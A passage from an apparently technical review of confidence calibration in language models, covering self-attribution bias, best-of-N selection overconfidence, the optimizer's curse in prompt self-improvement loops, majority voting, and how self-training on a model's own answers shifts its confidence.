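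The two versions also differ in wording and layout, not only in attribution. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers wrote "your answer" if the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" if it was in the user's. The first version spreads the text over three turns, while the second puts it all in one message. Such details can affect confidence. Kim and Kang changed token confidence by changing only the text before a fixed answer.

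Meyer and colleagues' results suggest how much of the difference could be due to wording. They asked for confidence in the same fixed answers with two other prompts, a paraphrase and a question about the probability that the answer was wrong. Individual scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. The average shifts on MMLU were two to six times as large and went in the same direction for every model, so wording probably does not explain most of them. Wording could explain the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose confidence rose by only 0.015 for percentages and 0.025 for phrases.

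Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings, but ratings rose when the code appeared in the assistant's turn. This suggests that where the code appears affects the ratings more than telling the model who wrote it.

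The rise was largest for code the model had written itself, and smaller or absent for another model's code. If the same is true of question answering, the multiple-choice test could underestimate the effect of attribution in ordinary use, because it presents answers the model did not write as the model's own. The results without answer options do not support this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the answers in those tests as self-generated, yet the effect on MMLU was smaller than with options. But the two results are hard to compare, because removing the options also changes the task. A cleaner test would use answers the model had freely written, keep the wording and number of turns the same, and change only whom the answers are attributed to.

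The effect does not depend on having a list of alternatives, since it also appears in tests without options, for both numerical and free-text answers. All of these tests used questions with definite answers, so they don't show how models rate their own advice or essays.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A rival explanation for overconfidence does not involve authorship. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. For each trivia question, they sampled up to 30 answers from a model, inserted each into the prompt and recorded the probability of every possible confidence rating. They then compared these distributions in pairs, using a divergence measure that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.693. Most divergences were close to 0 for both models tested.

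This alone is weak evidence, because two wrong answers to the same question should both get a low rating. A stronger test replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the models still stated high confidence. An analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, also indicated that the confidence rating depended more on the question than on the answer.

If a model gives 75% to any answer, its ratings of four mutually exclusive options will add up to 300%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer a related explanation, which they call suggestibility, in which an uncertain model tends to accept a claim because someone has presented it. In their example, a model states 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 90% that he was born in 1990. Unlike attributing the answers to the model, either explanation could account for totals above 100% when the answers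 appear in the user's turn.

But a confidence score that always ignored the answer would not change when the same answer moved to another turn, unless the new format itself changed the score. The explanations can be combined, because Seo and colleagues tested only the assistant's turn, where the model stated its confidence right after its answer in the same response. A model might rate the question in that turn but examine the answer more closely when a user supplies it. This would fit a result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which models rated one group of wrong answers near zero in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's turn. Comparing how much confidence varies across the four options in each turn would test the idea more directly.

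A confidence score that ignores the answer can also avoid overconfidence if it matches the model's success rate on the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict from a trivia question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. But the letter grades and 0-to-9 scores that Seo and colleagues collected on MMLU had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.52 for three models. Those ratings did not even reflect the question's difficulty, so ignoring the answer cannot be the whole problem.

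Seo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to give different ratings to right and wrong answers to the same question. For Gemma 2, this lowered the ECE from 21.9% to 6.2% on trivia and from 21.0% to 5.6% on MMLU, which was not in the training data. After training, the model's confidence fell when the researchers hid the answer. Instructing the model to consider its answer had hardly helped. However, the training also taught the model which answers deserved high confidence, so the improvement does not prove that ignoring the answer had caused the original calibration error.

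### Errors in the model's own text

Attribution does more harm if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right answers, because the two become harder to tell apart. This happened with the bug fixes, where ratings of faulty code rose more than ratings of working code. Khullar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.99 when the model rated code in a new conversation, but 0.92 when it rated its own code in the next turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. A recalibration map that preserves the order of the scores cannot undo this loss. A test on other models' code would not have revealed it, because the AUROC there stayed at 0.99 even with the code in the assistant's turn.

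Models also tend to keep their first answer when they can see it. In one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers 17.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors without being asked to. It inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in this success rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. One Llama model recovered from 55.6% of errors in the user's message and 36.3% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 35%. The average across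 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

The models could often correct these errors. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because typical instruction-tuning examples contain almost no replies that correct their own mistakes. Models trained to reason at length are exposed to many such corrections, and their blind spot was small or even negative. The comparison again changes more than authorship, because the model starts a new turn after an error in the user's message but continues or ends the same reply after an error in its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of turn structure.

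Inserted errors are also easier for models to catch than their own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as part of the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, a model may lack the knowledge to recognize the error or make the same mistake again. Presenting an answer as the user's can therefore lower a model's confidence in it, but it exposes few of the model's own errors.

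## Choosing among a model's own answers by confidence

A model that cannot find the error in one of its answers may still get the question right on another attempt. Developers therefore often sample several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest confidence score. The score can come from the model that wrote the answers or from a separate verifier model. This best-of-N selection often raises accuracy, but it can make a calibrated score overconfident.

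### Why the best of eight answers is overconfident

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 80% of a model's samples have a confidence score of 0.9, and 95% of those are right. On hard questions, 20% have a score of 0.9, and 70% of those are right. All other samples score lower. Easy questions therefore supply four-fifths of the answers scored 0.9. Overall, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the answers with that score are right, so the score is calibrated at 0.9.

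Now the developer samples eight answers to each question and keeps one with the highest score. At least one of the eight scores 0.9 on nearly every easy question (1 − 0.2⁸) and on 83% of hard ones (1 − 0.8⁸). Hard questions account for 45% of the selected answers scored 0.9, up from 20%. The accuracy of these answers is (0.95 + 0.83 × 0.70)/1.83, or about 84%.

| Answers sampled per question | Easy questions with a 0.9 answer | Hard questions with a 0.9 answer | Accuracy of selected answers scored 0.9 |
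|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 85.7% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 83% | 83.6% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 82.5% |

Selection is still worthwhile here. If the remaining samples all score 0.4 and 40% of them are right, choosing the most confident of eight samples raises accuracy from 65% to 80%. But it also raises average confidence from 65% to 86%, so the chosen answers are right less often than their scores suggest.

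A fixed threshold on single answers does not cause this problem, because it accepts or rejects each answer based only on that answer's score. Best-of-N selection also depends on the other answers' scores, which contain information about how hard the question is. A selected answer that scores 0.9 can therefore have different chances of being right. If all eight answers score 0.9, the question is almost certainly easy, and the selected answer has a 95% chance of being right. If four do, the question is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance is 82.5%. If only one does, the question is almost certainly hard, and the chance is 70%.

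The problem arises because all the answers are to the same question. If the developer instead picked the highest-scoring of eight answers, each to a different randomly drawn question, the other answers' scores would give no information about whether the selected answer was right, and 90% of selected answers scored 0.9 would be right.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *StartLux-Decision*. They assume that answers to easier questions tend to score higher, and that among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are right at least as often. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of winning answers with a given score can't rise as N grows. An answer that scores 0.85 wins only if every rival scores lower, which is less likely on an easy question. Adding rivals therefore makes a winner with this score more likely to come from a hard question.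 In the density-ratio identity, this corresponds to giving more weight to answers that are right less often than their score implies.

### Verifiers that choose among many answers

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect with StartLux-Decision, a family of models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a decision. They used the 9-billion-parameter version as a verifier. When it scored single answers, 92% of those it gave 80–90% confidence were right, so it was slightly underconfident. When it chose the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the chosen answers in that confidence range were right.

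As the worked example suggests, the verifier's scores for competing answers helped predict whether an answer was correct. The researchers took answers that the verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and grouped them by its average score for the competing answers. Accuracy was 75.6% in the group with the lowest-scoring competing answers, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the group with the highest-scoring ones.

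Ordinary recalibration on single answers did not eliminate overconfidence in the selected answers. The team tested nine verifiers, including four chat models, on arithmetic and reasoning problems. After recalibration, confidence in the selected answers was too high in 111 of 113 pairs of answering model and verifier at N = 16. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with N in all 126 runs the team examined.

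The paper's remedy is to fit the correction on answers that went through the same selection. The calibrator is a logistic regression on the winner's score, the average score of all candidates, N and log N, followed by isotonic regression. The average score roughly indicates how hard the question is. A second theorem in the paper explains why this can work. If a score is calibrated even given everything else that decides which answer wins, it stays calibrated after selection.

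For best-of-N selection, conventional calibration left average confidence 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points above accuracy. With the new calibrator, the difference was between −1.2 and +0.3 points. The paper also tested systems that send uncertain questions to a larger model or to a longer round of reasoning. Across all 184 settings, the difference ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 points with conventional calibration and from −2.7 to +2.1 points with the new calibrator. These figures are average signed errors, so a small one does not guarantee a small ECE. On datasets unlike those used to fit the calibrator, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained.

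Choosing the most confident answer can also make an acceptance threshold unreliable if the threshold was set on single answers. Zhuang and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. When they applied thresholds set on single answers to the best of 16, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs. When they set the thresholds on selected answers instead, the error rate did not exceed 5% in any pair.

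Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, independently found the same problem in tests of two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, using 74 or 122 calibration problems. The procedure sets a threshold only if the calibration data show with enough certainty that errors will stay below a target, and otherwise accepts nothing. Balaji scored answers by token probabilities or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When the procedure was applied to the best of 32 answers, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four combinations of model and score. The procedure set a threshold in at most 14% of trials, and these figures come only from those trials. Calibrating on selected answers restored the guarantee, but the procedure then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four combinations. Correct calibration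 after selection can require many more labeled problems than a small team has.

### When more samples lower accuracy

In Balaji's experiment, sampling more answers also sometimes reduced accuracy. On one model, choosing by the probe was most accurate with two samples, and accuracy fell by as much as 3.3 points with more, although the uncertainty was wide. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains such declines by comparing the highest scores of right and wrong answers. As the number of samples grows, the chosen answer's score moves further into the top end of the distribution, so accuracy eventually depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common there.

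Suppose 60% of a model's samples are right and 39% are wrong with lower scores than any right answer. The remaining 1% are wrong but convincing, and score 0.99, higher than any right answer. Best-of-N then succeeds if there is at least one right answer and no convincing wrong one. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ, so accuracy is 60% with one sample and 92% with eight, but only 13% with 200. On single samples, the convincing wrong answers add only about 0.01 to the ECE, so a calibration test could easily miss the error that causes most failures at N = 200.

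### The optimizer's curse

Selection can also favor options that ordinary measurement noise makes look better than they are. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to get that much less than the estimate.

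Estimates can be correct on average for each option without being calibrated. In this example, an option with an estimate of 0.85 is worth zero, so a calibrated estimate would be zero regardless of the measurement. More generally, the noisier estimates are, the more they need to shrink toward the average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this to systems that improve themselves. In these loops, a model proposes K changes to its own instructions, and the system tests each changed version on n questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The score is accuracy on a small test rather than confidence in one answer, but it is also an imperfect basis for choosing among a model's outputs.

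Let s be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and e that of the measurement errors specific to each change. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and the share of their variance that reflects real differences is h² = s²/σ². If κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4, the expected overstatement of the best-measured change is

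E[measured gain − true gain] = (1 − h²) σ κ.

The formula assumes normal distributions and new test questions in every round. If questions are reused, the formula needs another term, because the current version's measurement error affects every comparison. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an equivalent formula and lists best-of-N sampling as one of its applications.

If s is 3 points and e is 4 points, σ is 5 points and h² is 0.36. With four proposed changes, the winner's measured gain is on average 5.2 points above the average gain, but only 1.9 of those points are real and the other 3.3 are noise. Using four times as many test questions would halve e and reduce the noise to 1.1 points.

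Keeping only changes that seem to help makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. If a change lowers accuracy by one standard error, e, it looks like an improvement only when measurement error raises its score by more than e. That happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages about 1.5e.

### Self-improvement loops in practice

Hu and Tang tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on TREC (classifying questions), Banking77 (classifying banking requests) and GSM8K (mathematics problems). In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system chose among them using 16, 64 or 256 questions, which it reused in later rounds, and the researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions.

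The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. In a study with preregistered hypotheses, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above true accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. A larger selection set also led to better final instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K.

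For changes accepted in the first round, the theory's predictions of how much the gains were overstated were right on average. With 16 questions, the observed overstatement was 9.1 points, and the prediction, which also allowed for the acceptance step, was 9.0. Results in individual settings differed from their predictions by several points. In later rounds, the overstatement for accepted changes was smaller than the theory predicts for new questions. This is probably because luck on the same questions has already inflated the current version's score, which a new version has to beat.

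This may also explain why stricter acceptance rules did not help. In theory, the best rule accepts a change only if its expected true gain is positive given all the measurements. With independent errors and an average true effect of μ, the rule requires a measured gain above −μe²/s², so accepting any measured improvement is best only if changes have no effect on average. If the average change lowers the score by 2 points, and s and e are 3 and 4 as before, the threshold is 3.6 points.

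Over complete runs with 16 questions, however, none of the stricter rules in the registered study reliably beat the simple one. A version of the theoretical rule, calibrated on a pilot run, ended 2.1 points lower on average. A rule that chose a change on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. A conventional significance test rejected so many changes that it lost 7.4 points of true gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger one.

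The overstatement also occurred with good starting instructions and outside the researchers' own loop. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B revised an already good instruction using 16 questions, the reported gain on TREC was 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, selected instructions with a measured gain of 18.8 points on Banking77 and a true gain of 1.2 points. Some noise remains even with larger question sets. For GEPA with nine candidates and 100 questions from HotpotQA, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that chance alone would produce a median gain of 2.6 points.

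Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and last versions on questions never used for selection. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The test took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself did with 16 questions. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small improvement, and confirming one would take a few hundred questions.

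The evaluator must use these new questions to test the selected version directly. Bastani and colleagues show that a separate dataset does not remove the bias if the evaluator uses it only to train another model that predicts the outcomes of the chosen options. In their examples, selection favored options that the predictive models systematically overrated, even though these models were accurate and calibrated on the original data. In a self-improvement loop, the evaluator can run the selected version and grade its answers.

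### Majority vote and self-certainty

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, needs no separate confidence score. The developer samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. This reinforces the answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. On a question with two possible answers, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time.

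Self-certainty was designed for cases where voting is impossible, such as programs, which are nearly always all different. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j)),

where n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. It measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51 and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. Because self-certainty has no upper limit and isn't a probability, it can rank answers but can't be calibrated without a further conversion.

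Kang and colleagues also combined the two methods in a form of Borda voting. They ranked N responses by self-certainty and counted the final answer of the response at rank r as (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes. This is majority voting when p = 0, and a very large p selects the top-ranked response's answer. The table shows the methods' accuracies for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset.

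| Selection rule | GSM8K, 8 samples | GSM8K, 64 samples | MATH, 8 samples | MATH, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3% | 88.9% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 91.0% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Choosing an answer by self-certainty was more accurate than generating a single answer, but majority vote was better wherever answers could match. Combining the two methods added at most 0.7 points over majority vote in these tests, and some of that gain may be a selection effect because the researchers compared several values of p on the same data. On programming problems, where there were no matching answers for majority vote to count, self-certainty beat always choosing the most likely token for both models tested.

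Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty across its responses gave 46.9% accuracy on MATH with eight samples and 32.9% with 64, both well below the accuracy of a single sample. The optimizer's curse is a plausible explanation. An answer that appears only once has an average based on one response, so that average can easily be extreme, and a larger sample contains more such answers.

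Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions in a test and still raise the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 responses to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 70 points. Both models are small and old, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

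Strong agreement among samples did not guarantee a right answer. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's majority answers on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Stronger models make fewer errors but can repeat them just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which both models were right about 90% of the time. Sixty percent of their errors were on questions where the answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question.

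### Ranking answers to the same question

A selection rule can make a difference only on questions where the model's samples include both right and wrong answers, so *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares rules only on those questions. The confidence score has to rank right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and neither ECE nor the usual AUROC measures this.

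Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate the difference with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Suppose its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. These confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, and if the two kinds of question are equally common, their AUROC is 0.95. But they can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both answers get the same score.

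They therefore measure within-question discrimination, which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. They also test how useful each kind of confidence is for weighted voting. The simplest version adds up the confidence scores of matching answers. If three samples answer 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each and two answer 15 with 0.9 each, the totals are 1.5 and 1.8, so 15 wins despite having fewer votes.

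The table shows averages over nine models and four reasoning datasets. ECE is measured after temperature scaling. The last column shows how many fewer samples a ten-sample weighted vote needed than a majority vote of the same accuracy.

| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
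| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. Ranking the scores by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved. The comparison covers only four scores, and it doesn't show that good calibration is harmful, since P(True) had the second-lowest ECE and was the most useful. Voting with P(True) on ten samples did as well as an ordinary majority vote on 18.6, but with equal numbers of samples it improved accuracy by only about 1%.

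In Bahuguna's data, one score distinguished between questions but not between answers to the same question. The score was the answer's margin, the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the next best. Over all questions, 82.0% of right answers had a margin above 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. Within questions, the average difference was −1.4 points and could have been zero. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority answer, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats. Bahuguna suggests that the model had already chosen an answer during its reasoning and the final token only recorded it.

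Calibration also matters after a rule has chosen an answer, because a user has to decide whether to trust it. A verifier that evaluates all the candidates together can improve both the choice and the confidence. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trained such a verifier and applied it to 64 candidates per question. On AMC12, a set of competition mathematics problems, its choices were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored candidates separately. On the harder AIME problems, its Brier score over the candidates was about half that of a probe that evaluated one answer at a time.

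## Fine-tuning a model on its own answers

Developers can also sample a model's answers, select some, and train the model on them. This saves the cost of human labels. It also happens by accident when training data from the web includes the model's earlier output. In the simplest case, the expected change in the model's confidence from each round of self-training is zero, although much of the research assumes that each round makes the model more confident.

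### Exact samples have zero expected gradient

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each training answer. Suppose a developer samples an answer y from the model's own distribution p, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation, and takes one gradient step on it. Weighting every possible answer by its probability gives the expected gradient:

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

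In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show that self-training need not raise a model's confidence, because the updates can cancel on average. For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and one logit controls the choice. Training on a sampled A raises the logit by 0.3 times the step size, and training on a sampled B lowers it by 0.7 times the step size. The model samples A 70% of the time, so the average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

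If the developer filters the answers and trains only on those in some set K, the sum in the same calculation covers only K, and the expected gradient becomes the gradient of the probability that an answer passes the filter. Training then makes passing answers more likely, so filtering for right answers raises accuracy and filtering for confident ones raises confidence. Truncated sampling works like a filter on tokens, because it drops the unlikely ones.

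The argument also fails under repeated passes, because the weights change after one step and the same answer is no longer a sample from the current model. In the example, with a step size of 1, sampling A raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.76 after one pass and 0.80 after two. Sampling B lowers A's probability to 0.54 and then 0.40. The average entropy falls from 0.611 nats to 0.594 after one pass and 0.552 after two. The second pass lowers it by more than twice as much as the first, because it moves the model further toward an answer chosen by a single random draw.

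### Random drift and model collapse

Even the single pass lowered entropy slightly, although its expected gradient was zero. Suppose that in each round a developer samples N answers to the question and refits the model so that its probabilities match the shares in the sample. The probability p of answer A stays at 0.7 on average. But each refit preserves the sample's chance imbalances, so the variance p(1 − p) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per round. With N = 10, it falls by about 65% on average over ten rounds. Eventually all N sampled answers are the same, and the refitted model gives the other answer zero probability, so it never appears in later samples.

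*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves in general that when a model learns only from samples of its own distribution, the distribution eventually collapses to a single point. This happens even though the distribution's averages form a martingale, so the expected next value always equals the current one.

This drift makes the model overconfident even though the training does not systematically favor overconfidence. Suppose the model starts out calibrated, so that A is right on 70% of such questions. A randomly sampled answer is then right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the model's average confidence in its sampled answers is also 0.58. With N = 10, accuracy stays at 58% on average, but average confidence rises to 0.62 after one round and 0.85 after ten.

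The example exaggerates the speed, because real fine-tuning takes small steps and the same weights produce the answers to every question. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for gradient steps. If entropy is a concave function of the weights over the range of possible updates, noise in the updates lowers expected entropy, although entropy may rise in any one round. This also holds if the developer trains the model away from every sample. The gradient's variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers per prompt, so larger samples slow the drift. In the refitting example, starting with ten answers and doubling the number each round would preserve about 81% of the original variance forever. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also treats recursive training as a random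 walk, and derives how large the synthetic samples must be to prevent collapse.

Model collapse is the gradual loss of information about real data when models train on earlier models' output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a common defense, which is to add each round's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

A model trained on its own text can lose vocabulary while the Shannon entropy of its word frequencies stays nearly the same. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds, using untruncated samples at a temperature of 1. The model's text contained 24% fewer distinct words per 13,000 words, but it also used the most common words less often, and the two changes nearly canceled out in the entropy. This pattern alone does not indicate damage, because fine-tuning on human text could produce it while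 improving the model's predictions.

Software can also make collapse look faster than it is. The theory assumes new random draws in every round, but the program that generates the text may reuse the old ones. *Break Step* (2026) reports that seven models quickly lost vocabulary when the draws repeated but kept it when each request had its own random seed.

### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested how fine-tuning a model on its own answers affects its confidence, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia and search questions in at most 32 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They then fine-tuned the model for two passes on all its answers, right or wrong, and used the fine-tuned model in the next round. They ran the loop with three random seeds.

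After each round, confidence was measured on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU, using the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. The questions and their options stayed the same in every round, and none of the questions overlapped with the training questions, so they form a reference distribution.

Before training, the model was right on 57.3% of the test questions, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Its ECE of 0.391 was almost entirely due to overconfidence. Its ECE rose by only 0.015 over five rounds, but this small rise is misleading because the model had little room to become more confident. A drop in ECE would also be misleading, because anything that lowers the model's confidence appears to be an improvement.

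The researchers therefore calibrated the starting model on half of the test questions, which required an average temperature of 10.5. They applied the same temperature to the model after the last round and calculated average confidence minus accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. This "drift" is the average residual with its sign reversed, so a positive value means overconfidence.

| On the fixed test | Before training | After five rounds |
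|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Drift from the calibrated start | – | +0.049 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but confidence rose. The ranking also became worse at the top, where users are most likely to trust an answer. Among the most confident fifth (120 answers), 104 were right before training and an average of 96 were right afterwards. Average precision, a measure of ranking that gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the decline was statistically significant for every seed.

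### Why the model became more confident

Sumit and colleagues tracked the per-token entropy of the answers the model wrote for training. In the standard loop, it fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. They then removed the loop's departures from exact sampling one at a time.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Drift on the fixed test | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 79.5% | +0.049 | 3 |
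| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | +0.026 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% | −0.003 | 3 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | −0.017 | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | −0.073 | 1 |

Truncation makes the model more confident, which in turn strengthens the effect of truncation in later rounds. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler always picks the top token if its probability is at least 0.95. That was the case at 73% of steps in the starting model and 90% after five rounds, so less of the model's remaining uncertainty reached the training data as its confidence grew.

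Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to fitting each answer twice and the rest to truncation. Their control makes the first part less clear, because the second pass seems to do harm partly by repeating answers and partly by adding training steps. With two passes over all the answers, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Two passes over half the answers, which halved the number of steps, raised this to 88.1%. One pass over all the answers, which took the same number of steps without repetition, raised it to 94.4%.

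### Stable entropy on generated answers, falling confidence on the test

Training for one pass over exact samples comes closest to the conditions of the zero-gradient argument. As expected from the argument, the entropy of the model's own answers barely changed, from 0.292 nats in the first round to 0.296 four rounds later. But the model did not stay stable on the fixed test, where its confidence ended 0.073 below its accuracy.

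This result comes from a single seed, and nobody has repeated the run. The drift of −0.073 is probably more than chance, because the standard deviation of the drift was never above 0.021 in the runs with three seeds. Accuracy rose by 0.009 to 0.582, which explains only a small part of the gap.

Other runs lost entropy but drifted little on the test. For example, the model trained twice on half of its answers lost about 40% of its entropy over four rounds, while its drift on the test was −0.003. A developer who monitored only the entropy of generated answers would have worried about this model and approved the one that had become underconfident on the test.

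The zero-gradient argument does not explain the difference. If the average change in the weights is zero, the average change in confidence should also be zero, to a first approximation, on every question, not only the training questions. The remaining effects come from noise, the optimizer and the step size, and may differ between short trivia answers and multiple-choice letters. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently raises confidence, while giving more weight to uncertain tokens lowers it. This explanation fits their runs, but they did not test it separately.

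Constant entropy also doesn't show that the model stayed calibrated on its own answers, because Sumit and colleagues did not compare its confidence in those answers with their accuracy.

### Remedies and recalibration without new labels

Sumit and colleagues tested several methods that other researchers had proposed against collapse or overconfidence. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. With γ = 2, a token at 0.9 has weight 0.01 and one at 0.5 has weight 0.25. Sumit and colleagues also trained on two exact samples per question, and replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the datasets.

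| Training method, three seeds each | AUROC | Drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
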